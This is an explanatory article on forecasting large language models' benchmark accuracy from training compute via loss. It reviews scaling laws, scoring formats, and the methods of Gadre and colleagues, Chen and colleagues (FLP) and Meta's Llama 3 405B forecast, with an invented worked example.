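# Two-stage prediction of benchmark accuracy from training compute through loss

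## How compute, loss and benchmark accuracy are linked

Two-stage prediction forecasts the benchmark scores of a large language model, called the target model, before its developer trains it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and the score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. The developer first trains a series of small models, called ladder models, with the recipe intended for the target model, and fits two curves to their results. Step 1 uses the first curve to estimate a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) from the amount of computation used to train it. Step 2 uses the second curve to estimate benchmark accuracy from loss. To forecast the target model's accuracy, the developer puts its planned computation into step 1 and the resulting loss into step 2.

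*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can typically afford only one training run at the largest size. They therefore have to make the important choices beforehand.

### Loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averages this loss over many tokens and reports it in nats, the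 unit that goes with the natural logarithm. An average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a choice among e², or about 7.4, equally likely tokens, and this number is called the model's perplexity.

Forecasters measure loss on two kinds of text. General validation loss is a model's loss on ordinary text that the developer kept out of the training data. Task loss is its loss on only the correct answers to one benchmark's questions, with each question given as context.

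Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because long tokens are harder to predict than short ones but there are fewer of them. Bits per byte corrects for this:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token) / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

In *Parameter Golf* (2026), a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averages about 2.4 bytes per token, and one with 8,192 tokens averages about 3.7. A model at exactly 1 bit per byte would therefore have a loss of 1.66 nats per token with the smaller vocabulary and 2.56 with the larger one, despite predicting the same text equally well. Bits per byte also measures how far a compressor using the model's probabilities could shrink the text, which at 1 bit per byte is to an eighth of its size. However, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports that bits per byte favours one tokenization algorithm, SuperBPE,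 over the more common BPE even when the models are untrained. This bias matters when comparing models from different developers, but hardly at all within a ladder, where every model uses the same tokenizer.

### Compute and the loss law

Compute, in this literature, means the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a training run. A model uses each of its N parameters about once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so running it forward costs about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice that. Kaplan and colleagues added the two and got 6N per token, or for D training tokens

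C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out the computation that grows with context length, which is usually a small share of the total. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a power law as parameters, data or compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The gains are slow: doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and proposed the form that most later work uses:

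L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since no one can foresee every word of a text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β the penalty for having trained it on finite data. The constants have to come from a fit, and the original fit went wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a published figure and refitted the law; it emerged that the original optimiser had stopped too early. Their version is

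L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla this gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 1.97 nats. The floor of 1.82 makes up nearly all of the loss, so further scaling could reduce it by at most 0.16. The constants are also much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of the estimate. Quite different sets of constants can fit the same data almost as well as the chosen ones, yet give different predictions when the law is extrapolated.

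With compute fixed, a developer can train a larger model or use more tokens, and the law predicts the lowest loss at some balance between the two. Hoffmann and colleagues put that balance at 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens for one with 67 billion, which gives the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

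About 20 tokens per parameter has held up as a rule of thumb. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also gives a ratio near 20, whereas the faulty constants had implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) counts the original models' parameters in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, and the best ratio stays near 20 each time. But *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives the ratio from fitted coefficients, so the optimum can differ for another dataset or architecture. The best ratio may also change with scale. *Skaling* (2026) compares allocations for a budget of 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, one order of magnitude beyond the data behind the fits. At that budget, the Chinchilla formula gives nearly 380 tokens per parameter, while the rival fits fall to between 20 and 40.

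Many developers deliberately train small models on more tokens than the loss-minimising split would give them. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) call this over-training in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. It wastes some training compute but yields a model that is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters) was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025) estimated that this ratio had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 among models with downloadable weights.

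Under the refitted law, over-training raises the loss for a given amount of compute. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of about 2.02 nats, while the best split of the same compute, with roughly 80 billion parameters, gives 1.97, almost 3% lower. Step 1 can therefore predict loss from compute alone only if the ladder and the target have similar ratios of tokens to parameters. Otherwise it needs N and D separately.

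### How benchmarks turn answers into scores

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, gives the example of a school science question about which material makes up most of the Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In ranked classification, also known as the cloze format, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer:" but no list of options. The scoring program appends each option in turn and computes the probability that the model assigns to that text. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. This penalizes long options, because each additional token multiplies in another probability below one, so most scorers divide the log-probability by the option's length. When the options contain unusual phrases, Gu and colleagues compare each option's probability with its probability without the question,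 because "whirlpool bath" is a rarer string than "bathtub" regardless of the question. Ranked classification cannot properly handle options such as "none of the above".

In lettered multiple choice, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the scorer compares only the probabilities of the letters. A model has to learn this format before its score can reflect its knowledge. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424, a model with 7 billion parameters, through its training. Its lettered score on MMLU stayed at the level of guessing until about 400 billion tokens, while its ranked classification score was already improving. Strong models score higher in the lettered format. Llama 3 70B, for example, scores 93.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, in the lettered format and 69.0% in ranked classification.

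In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) measured how much signal each format gives during training. Across models with 2 billion parameters, ranked classification won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, and the lettered format won 20%. On three models with 7 billion parameters or more, the figures were 61% and 38%, though three models are weak evidence for a trend.

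Ranked classification is the natural format for a ladder because ladder models are small. However, the forecast is then for the target model's ranked-classification score, which for a strong model can be well below the score its developer would report.

In the remaining method, the model writes an answer and a program checks it. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning in many languages, allows up to 2,048 tokens of output and then looks for the answer by string matching. *FineWeb2* (2025) gives partial credit for overlapping words on its generative tasks, because exact matching is noisier and is sensitive to trivial differences in wording. Exact matching suits mathematics better, because a nearly right number is still wrong.

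The chance level is the accuracy of random guessing. It is 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. On three tests of everyday reasoning, it is 20% for CommonsenseQA (five options), 33% for Social IQa (three) and 50% for PIQA (two). It is practically zero when the answer is free text. These differences make raw scores on different benchmarks hard to compare. One option Qian and colleagues include is to rescale accuracy as (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance), so that 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score. A raw score of 60% then becomes 0.2 on PIQA and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA.

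### Why the forecast goes through loss

Gadre and colleagues observe that developers compare models by benchmark scores far more than by loss, so a forecast of loss alone would be of little use to them. Extrapolating accuracy directly from small models is also unpromising, because each question is scored as right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. Even if the probability of the right answer rises steadily during training, accuracy on that question stays at zero until the right answer becomes more probable than every other option, and then jumps to one.

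*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows that scores become harder to predict from compute as log-probabilities are converted into accuracy. The study used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measured how closely the score on each question tracked compute at each stage of scoring. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options summed to one reduced that share to 40%. The correlation was weaker still for accuracy, which depends only on whether the right answer is the most probable option.

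Accuracy may not improve when the loss on the right answer falls, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose that, as models grow, the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 4% while that of a plausible wrong answer rises from 2% to 5%. The loss on the right answer falls by 1.4 nats, but the model still gets the question wrong.

That result supports step 1 but gives some reason to doubt step 2. Task loss, as defined above, contains no information about the wrong options, so the two-stage method relies on the wrong options behaving regularly enough, over hundreds or thousands of questions, for a single curve to map loss to accuracy.

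### The two steps in formulas and in an invented example

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted both curves to small ladder models and tested the forecasts on two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their formulas serve as the reference here:

Step 1: L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Step 2: accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀)))

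The curve in step 2 is called the link function. Here it is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, though other researchers have used other curves. At high loss it flattens out at b, which is close to the chance level. The total rise in accuracy is a, L₀ is the loss at which half of that rise has occurred, and k, which is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls, sets the steepness. The curve is flat at both ends because a model with very high loss can only guess and no model can exceed 100%.

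The following numbers are invented. Let a benchmark have four options, let all models share one ratio of tokens to parameters, so that compute alone can stand in for N and D, and let the true curves be

L = 0.5 + 0.6 × (C/10^20)^−0.1

accuracy = 25 + 75 / (1 + exp(10 × (L − 0.8)))

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Accuracy | Effect of a 2% error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.10 | 29% | 0.7 points |
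| 10^22 | 0.88 | 48% | 2.8 points |
| 10^24 | 0.74 | 74% | 2.5 points |

A developer whose ladder runs from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs in tenfold steps would see losses of 1.45, 1.26 and 1.10, a steady decline that is easy to extrapolate. The accuracies would be 25.1%, 25.8% and 28.6%. With about a percentage point of random noise in each score, they would barely differ from guessing and would give no basis for predicting 74%.

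The last column of the table follows from the slope of the sigmoid, because a small error in loss produces an error in accuracy of about the loss error times the slope. The slope here is 750 × s × (1 − s) points per unit of loss, where s is the fraction of the climb already completed. Near chance, s is almost zero and the curve is flat, so a 2% error in a loss of 1.10 moves the forecast by less than a point. At 10^24 FLOPs the curve is steep. A 2% error in a loss of 0.74 is about 0.015 and the slope is about 171, so the forecast is off by 2.5 points. The forecast error is largest in the middle of the climb, where a 2% error in loss moves the forecast by 3 points. Above the middle, the curve flattens again and the forecast error shrinks.

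Even 2% is a demanding standard for step 1, because 0.5 of the 0.74 loss is a floor that scaling doesn't change. The power law has to predict the remaining 0.24, and a 2% error in the total loss, about 0.015, is 6% of that.

Even when the predicted loss is correct, a badly fitted link function can give the wrong accuracy. For example, another sigmoid that levels off at 75% instead of 100%, with its midpoint at a loss of 0.84, differs from the true curve by about a tenth of a point at 10^20 FLOPs and by less at smaller scales. Results from a ladder that ends there could not distinguish the two curves, yet at 10^24 FLOPs this sigmoid gives 62% and the true curve gives 74%. The forecaster therefore needs some ladder models that score well above chance, or must assume where the curve levels off.

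### Measuring the error of a forecast

Absolute error is the distance between forecast and actual accuracy in percentage points. Relative error divides that distance by the actual accuracy:

relative error = |forecast − actual| / actual × 100%

Authors report prediction error either relative to the model's actual score or in percentage points, and sometimes use both in the same paper, so a relative error of "2%" is easy to misread as "2 points". A relative error of 2% is 1.5 points if the target model scores 74%, but only 0.6 points if it scores 30%. Claiming a relative error of 2% is therefore always stricter than claiming an error of 2 points, especially on benchmarks where models score low.

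Both measures make a forecast look better than it is when accuracy is near chance. On a four-option benchmark, a guess of 25% for every model requires no training runs and is still within 2 points of the score of a model that gets 27%.

It also matters which loss is used in step 2. A researcher who has already trained the target model can use its measured loss, which tests the link function alone. A real forecast is made before that loss exists, so it has to use the predicted loss. The error of the resulting accuracy forecast is the chained error, the only one of these figures that measures the error of a forecast made before the training run. It can be larger than the error of either step, or smaller if the two errors happen to offset each other. In the invented example, a predicted loss 2% too high lowers the accuracy forecast at 10^24 FLOPs by about 2.6 points. If the fitted sigmoid were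 2 points too high there, the two errors would mostly cancel and leave a chained error of little more than half a point.

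## Gadre and colleagues: average error predicted from general validation loss

In 2024, Gadre and colleagues published the first full test of the two-stage method. They used general validation loss as the intermediate variable and predicted one number for each target model, its average error over a set of benchmarks. Later forecasters kept the two stages but often changed the curve or replaced general validation loss with task loss.

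### The testbed

The researchers first trained 435 small models to find good values for settings such as width, depth and batch size. They kept four configurations, with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters, and trained each on three public text datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. The number of training tokens ranged from 5 to 640 per parameter. Runs with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters brought the total to 104 models.

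All the models came from one codebase and one family of architectures. In the published version, Gadre and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Owen, who compared open models that also differed in architecture, training code and data.

The two main target models, both trained on RedPajama, tested different kinds of extrapolation. One had 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter, which is 32 times the usual 20. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

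### Step 1: a loss law that includes over-training

Gadre and colleagues plotted the part of the loss above its floor against compute on logarithmic axes. Models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters fell on a straight line, and the lines for different ratios were roughly parallel. Over-training therefore raises the curve without changing how fast loss falls as compute grows.

The same pattern follows from the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter, D/N. Since C = 6ND, the model has N = √(C/6M) parameters and D = √(CM/6) tokens. Substituting these into the law, and assuming that its two exponents α and β are equal, gives

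L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) · C^−η

where η is half of α. The term with a is the penalty for a small model, which grows as M rises. The term with b is the penalty for too little data, which shrinks.

The researchers fitted the four constants to only five models: the four configurations at 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest one again at 320. Together, these runs took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or about 100 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Five points can hardly test a curve with four constants, so the evidence for the law comes from its forecasts for larger models. For both targets, the over-trained 1.4B model and the 6.9B model, the predicted loss on C4's validation text was within 0.7% of the measured loss. The 1.4B model used about 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined, and the 6.9B model about 240 times as much.

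Forecasts on other validation text were sometimes much worse. On RedPajama's own validation text, the over-trained 1.4B model did better than predicted, and the forecast was off by 15.4%. Gadre and colleagues suspect that the model's many training tokens included near-duplicates of the validation documents. Forecasts were also poor on program code for models trained on C4, which is filtered for English. On German text, surprisingly, the error stayed below 8%.

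### Step 2: the exponential link

For the second step, Gadre and colleagues proposed

error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

where error is 1 minus accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks. The constant ε is the ceiling that error approaches when loss is very high. The rest of the formula is the model's improvement on that ceiling: k sets its overall size, and γ sets how strongly it responds to loss. Because perplexity is e^L, the formula is also a power law in perplexity, error = ε − k · perplexity^−γ.

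For RedPajama the fit gave ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. With this γ, each one-nat fall in loss roughly doubles the gap between the error ceiling ε and the predicted error. The ceiling is fitted rather than set to the error from guessing, which would average about 81% on these benchmarks. The fitted curve exceeds that level for models weaker than any in the testbed.

The published constants for the two steps give these values:

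| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss from step 1 | Average error from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 20 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 5.41 | 81% |
| 411 million | 20 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 3.17 | 63% |
| 1.4 billion | 20 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 2.79 | 56% |
| 6.9 billion | 20 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 2.46 | 48% |
| 1.4 billion | 640 | 7.5 × 10^21 | 2.54 | 50% |

The over-trained model in the last row uses more compute than the 6.9B model but has a higher predicted loss and error. A law based on compute alone would rank them in the wrong order.

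Unlike a sigmoid, this curve keeps getting steeper as loss falls. Only the floor on the loss limits how low the predicted error can go. At a loss of 1.84, the fitted E for RedPajama, the average error would be about 26%. The curve suits models in the lower half of the rise in accuracy, where all of these were, but it will overestimate accuracy once accuracy starts to level off.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, saw such an overshoot on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. They fitted the exponential link to early checkpoints (saved copies) of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and extrapolated to the end of its training, about 18 times further on. The forecast was 9 points off for HellaSwag and 5.9 points off on average across ten separate benchmarks. Patel and colleagues attribute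 this to measuring the loss on ordinary web text rather than on the task. The overshoot could also occur because the curve doesn't level off.

### The forecasts, and why step 2 needed a larger model

To fit step 2, Gadre and colleagues added a sixth model to the five from step 1, with 1.4 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. That raised the compute to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOPs, still at least 20 times less than either target model used. They then chained the two steps to predict average error, with a relative error of 0.05% for the 6.9B model and 3.6% for the over-trained 1.4B model. These percentages are relative to the error rate, not to accuracy, and equal about 0.02 and 1.8 percentage points.

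The 0.05% figure is partly due to luck. Near a loss of 2.46, the fitted curve rises by about 27 points of error per nat, so the 0.7% miss in loss alone should have moved the forecast by almost half a point. The curve must have been off by a similar amount in the other direction. Results for 6.9B models trained on the other two collections give a better idea of the method's accuracy, with relative errors of 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% (about 1.4 points) on RefinedWeb.

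The sixth model accounts for almost nine tenths of the compute used for step 2. When the researchers left it out, the relative error for the 6.9B model rose from 0.05% to 10.64% on RedPajama and from 2.94% to 15.79% on RefinedWeb. On C4, the error rose only to 0.42%.

As in the invented example earlier, very small models are enough to fit step 1 but not step 2. In the table above, the 11M model does no better than guessing, and the best of the original small models trained at 20 tokens per parameter has an error of 63%. Without the sixth model, the link has to be extrapolated from 63% to 48% using only a few points from the flat end of the curve. The sixth model, at 56%, shows how steeply the curve bends.

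### Why Gadre and colleagues averaged over 17 tasks

Forecasts for single benchmarks were far worse than for the average. The table gives relative errors for the 6.9B models. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, while ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain school science questions.

| Benchmark | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
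| HellaSwag | 80% | 26% | 82% |
| ARC-Easy | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| OpenBookQA | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| LAMBADA | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

An 80% miss would make the forecast useless, since it would be 32 points off if a model's true error on HellaSwag were 40%. The single-task fits were also unstable. Leaving out the sixth model cut the HellaSwag miss on RefinedWeb from 82% to 6.5%, but on C4 it raised the OpenBookQA miss from 17% to 96%. If adding a larger and more informative model makes a fit much worse, either the curve has the wrong shape for that benchmark or noise dominates the fit.

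Both problems appeared when Gadre and colleagues plotted error against loss for every task. Error on ARC-Easy followed the exponential curve, but error on a set of computer-science exercises changed suddenly, and error on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, stayed around chance level. A later meta-analysis, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), counts only 18 of the 46 tasks as following a regular trend.

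Some of the tasks are also small. One has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes its score by 3 points but changes the average over 17 tasks by only 0.2. Averaging also smooths the curve, because tasks that improve suddenly at different losses produce a gradual improvement in the average.

Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and, to avoid measuring noise, kept only the 17 on which at least one of their 154M models scored at least 10 points above chance. This excluded MMLU, on which their models scored close to chance. The rule used only small models' results, so the target models' results did not influence the choice of tasks.

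The choice of tasks did not matter much. With all 46 tasks, the relative error in forecasting the average for the 6.9B models stayed below 3%. It stayed below 10% as the researchers required scores further above chance, until the threshold reached 40 points and very few tasks were left. The result for all 46 is less impressive than it looks because a task on which every model guesses adds a nearly constant number to the average, which makes the average easier to predict.

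Averaging accuracy over tasks is still common. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) lists it as a standard way to handle single-task accuracies that fluctuate between checkpoints, especially in small models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots average accuracy over five tasks against validation loss in bits per byte, and the points fall on a single curve across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited dataset.

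An average is useful for choosing between training recipes. Gadre and colleagues ranked nine of their larger models by predicted average error, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by actual average error. But a developer can't use the average to predict what a model will score on any particular benchmark.

### FLP: a straight line above the threshold

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, predict performance on each benchmark separately. They call their method FLP, for FLOPs to loss to performance. They fit it on 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters, all trained on RedPajama with roughly 185 tokens per parameter, and use it to predict the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

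Like Gadre and colleagues, Chen and colleagues had the problem that small models score near chance. On most of their six benchmarks, a model needed more than 5 × 10^20 FLOPs to do better than guessing, which left only three finished ladder models with useful scores. They got more data points by evaluating intermediate checkpoints, saved after every thirtieth of a training run. This assumes that models with the same loss have about the same accuracy, regardless of their size or how far through training they are.

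The method has three stages:

1. Fit a power law from compute to loss, using only the finished ladder models. The law is L = (C/C₀)^α, where α is negative, and has no floor.
2. Measure loss and benchmark score at the checkpoints, and discard every checkpoint that scores less than 5 points above chance.
3. Fit a straight line, score = w₀ + w₁L, to the checkpoints that remain.

The line describes only the part of the curve above the threshold. At higher losses it predicts scores below chance, which Chen and colleagues accept because they only want to forecast larger models. The straight lines explained 93% of the variation in scores on average, and a sigmoid gave worse forecasts in preliminary trials. The researchers also got worse forecasts when they used task loss as the middle variable, which they attribute to having too few data points.

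The chained forecasts had relative errors of at most 5% for the 7B model and 10% for the 13B model on all six benchmarks, much better than a direct fit from compute to score. These errors are relative to the score, so they are not comparable with those of Gadre and colleagues. The extrapolation was also shorter, as the targets used about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The 13B model was trained on the same number of tokens as the 7B model, or about 97 per parameter. A loss law based on compute alone cannot account for a ratio of tokens to parameters that differs from the ladder's, which may explain some of the larger error at 13B.

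Every ladder model scored at chance on MMLU and so had not passed the threshold, which meant their scores could not be used to fit a prediction. Chen and colleagues instead used checkpoints of the 7B model and forecast the 13B model's score with a relative error of 3.54%, but this required training a model with half the target's compute.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, tested the method on a harder task. They used eight smaller models to forecast a 70B model's scores on eight benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. The loss-based forecasts missed by 5.29 points on average and by 9.39 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their own method, which groups questions by difficulty and extrapolates from compute, missed by 1.55 points on average. They used the loss-based method as a baseline and may have tuned it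 less carefully than their own.

Xu and colleagues also found evidence against the assumption behind using checkpoints. At equal training loss, smaller models could outscore larger ones on one benchmark. On GSM8K, models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) outscored models whose learning rate declined along a cosine curve. Mid-run checkpoints have a higher learning rate than finished models, so a line fitted to them may not fit the finished target model.

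### FLP-M: separate losses for separate kinds of text

A single average loss also fails as a predictor when the mixture of training data changes. If a developer adds code to the training data, loss on code falls and loss on ordinary prose may rise, so the average can stay the same while the model gets better at programming and worse at answering questions.

Chen and colleagues built a second method, FLP-M, for this case. It predicts loss separately on five kinds of validation text: mathematics, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and general web pages. Each prediction uses compute spent on general text and compute spent on code as separate inputs. A small neural network with three hidden units then turns the five losses into a benchmark score. Like FLP, it learns only from checkpoints that score above chance.

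The ladder for this test had models of up to 1B parameters with code shares from 0 to 50%, plus one 3B model with 30% code. The targets were 3B models with other code shares and a 7B model with 30% code. Relative errors were within 10% on most benchmarks but reached 20–30% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers. TriviaQA scores rose from below 12 to above 28 between 1B and 3B parameters, and the ladder had almost no models in that range.

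FLP-M could also help choose the mixture. For a 1B model, it predicted that the best share of code was 1% for RACE, a reading-comprehension test, and 22% for ARC-Challenge. Chen and colleagues trained a model with each share, and each did better on its benchmark than models trained on any of the ladder's six mixtures.

When Chen and colleagues applied FLP-M to the original 7B and 13B targets, where the mixture was fixed, its predictions were much worse than plain FLP's. The five losses had fallen together throughout the ladder, so they added little information beyond their average. Meanwhile, errors could enter through any of the five loss predictions, and the network could overfit. Separate losses are worth using only if the mixture varies within the ladder.

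*SuperValid* (2026) also uses one loss per domain, but it builds a validation set for each domain and replaces the neural network with a sigmoid that ranges from chance level to 100%. Other work keeps a single loss and more carefully chooses the text it is measured on. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) ranked its developers' models by loss and by average benchmark score. The rankings agreed 42% of the time when loss was measured on held-out training documents, 87% on selected web pages, and 93% on benchmark text. Agreement reached 94% on selected code, but the developers had picked those datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

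## Llama 3: forecasting one benchmark for a 405-billion-parameter model

While planning Llama 3 405B, its flagship model, Meta forecast the model's score on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, using task loss as the middle variable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the method and compares the forecast with the result. That model used 3,800 times as much compute as Meta's largest ladder run, a much longer extrapolation than Gadre and colleagues or Chen and colleagues attempted.

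### Choosing a size and a token count

Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, and had to divide it between parameters and training tokens. To find the best division, it trained models at ten smaller budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs. It tried several model sizes at each budget, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters overall. A larger model gets fewer tokens for the same compute, so loss plotted against tokens forms a U-shaped curve. Meta fitted a parabola to each curve and took the lowest point as the compute-optimal model for that budget.

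Training one model at every budget in these experiments takes about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs in total, so even ten models at every budget would use only 0.4% of the flagship's compute.

Meta then fitted a power law to the lowest points, where D* is the best number of tokens for compute C:

D* = 0.299 × C^0.537

Meta extrapolated this law to a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The extrapolation is long enough that the third decimal of the constants matters, and rounding them to 0.29 and 0.53 gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens. Meta also found that the U-shaped curves became flatter around their lowest points as compute grew, so dividing compute somewhat wrongly between parameters and tokens should do little harm. It chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

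Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, recovered the data points from Meta's published plot and fitted the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues directly to them. Compared with that fit, the parabolas overestimated the best token count by about 60%. This error wasted an estimated 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. The waste was modest for such a large error in the token count, as Meta had expected. The error also had little effect on the benchmark forecast, because a 6.5% difference in compute is tiny compared with the 3,800-fold extrapolation from the ladder to the target.

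Meta could choose the model's size from a loss forecast alone, but it also wanted to predict how the model would do on benchmarks. It said this was difficult because existing scaling laws typically predicted only next-token loss, and because laws fitted to small training runs could be noisy and unreliable.

### Step 1: from compute to the loss on correct answers

For the benchmark forecast, Meta used the compute-optimal models from the first experiment. It measured their loss on the correct answer to each ARC-Challenge question, normalised by the answer's length in characters, and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

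task loss = p − q × log₁₀ C

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers the predicted loss by the same amount, q. Judging by the axes of Meta's plot, q is roughly 0.04, and the loss falls from about 1.40 at 10^20 FLOPs to about 1.20 at the 405-billion-parameter model's compute budget.

The forecast can use compute as its only input because the ladder models and the flagship all have close to the mix of parameters and tokens that minimizes loss for their compute. The best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute. Meta's power law implies about 13 tokens per parameter at the smallest budget, 23 at the largest ladder budget and 42 at the flagship's budget, compared with the 39 it was trained on. The forecast doesn't apply to the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models, which Meta deliberately over-trained.

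The straight line has no lower limit, so if the true loss levels off as compute grows, the line will eventually predict a loss that is too low and an accuracy that is too high. Meta could not rule this out with its ladder of smaller models, which stopped 3.6 orders of magnitude short of the target compute. Meta also doesn't specify how it measured benchmark loss when a parabola's minimum fell between two model sizes it had trained.

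### Step 2: borrowing Llama 2 for the upper part of the curve

Meta then fitted a sigmoid that maps task loss to accuracy. As in the invented example, Meta could not tell from the ladder runs alone where the curve levels off, so it added its older Llama 2 models, which it had already trained with far more compute than any ladder run.

Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B lists ARC-Challenge scores for three Llama 2 models, each tested with 25 solved examples in the prompt. These scores indicate roughly where the Llama 2 points lie on Meta's forecast plot, which doesn't label them individually. The Llama 2 compute figures below are estimates from C ≈ 6ND, with D = 1.8 trillion training tokens.

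| Model | Compute (FLOPs) | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ladder run | 10^22 | not published |
| Llama 2 7B | 8 × 10^22 | 53.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8 × 10^23 | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 96.1% |

With these points, Meta had to extend the sigmoid only from about 85% upward. The points did not improve step 1, because Meta fitted the compute-to-loss line using only the ladder models.

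The borrowed models probably determined most of the sigmoid's shape. In *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) tested several developers' models on ARC-Challenge with and without the options in the prompt, and compared the results with the developers' reported scores. Meta had reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B, which matches ranked classification, but the same model scored 79.6% with the options listed. Meta's reported 92.9% for Llama 3 70B is only plausible with the options listed. Borchmann concludes that Meta switched formats between the two generations without announcing it.

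The flagship's score of 96.1% must also come from the easier format with listed options. But by Meta's power law, the largest compute-optimal model in its ladder had about 9 billion parameters and was trained on 195 billion tokens, half as many as OLMo-7B-0424 needed to beat chance on lettered MMLU questions. If Meta scored its ladder in the same format as the flagship, most of the ladder models were probably near the chance level of 25%, and the Llama 2 models supplied nearly all the information about how accuracy rises above chance.

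The format also matters when reusing published scores. If Meta had used its original score for Llama 2 70B instead of retesting the model, that data point would have been 28 percentage points too low.

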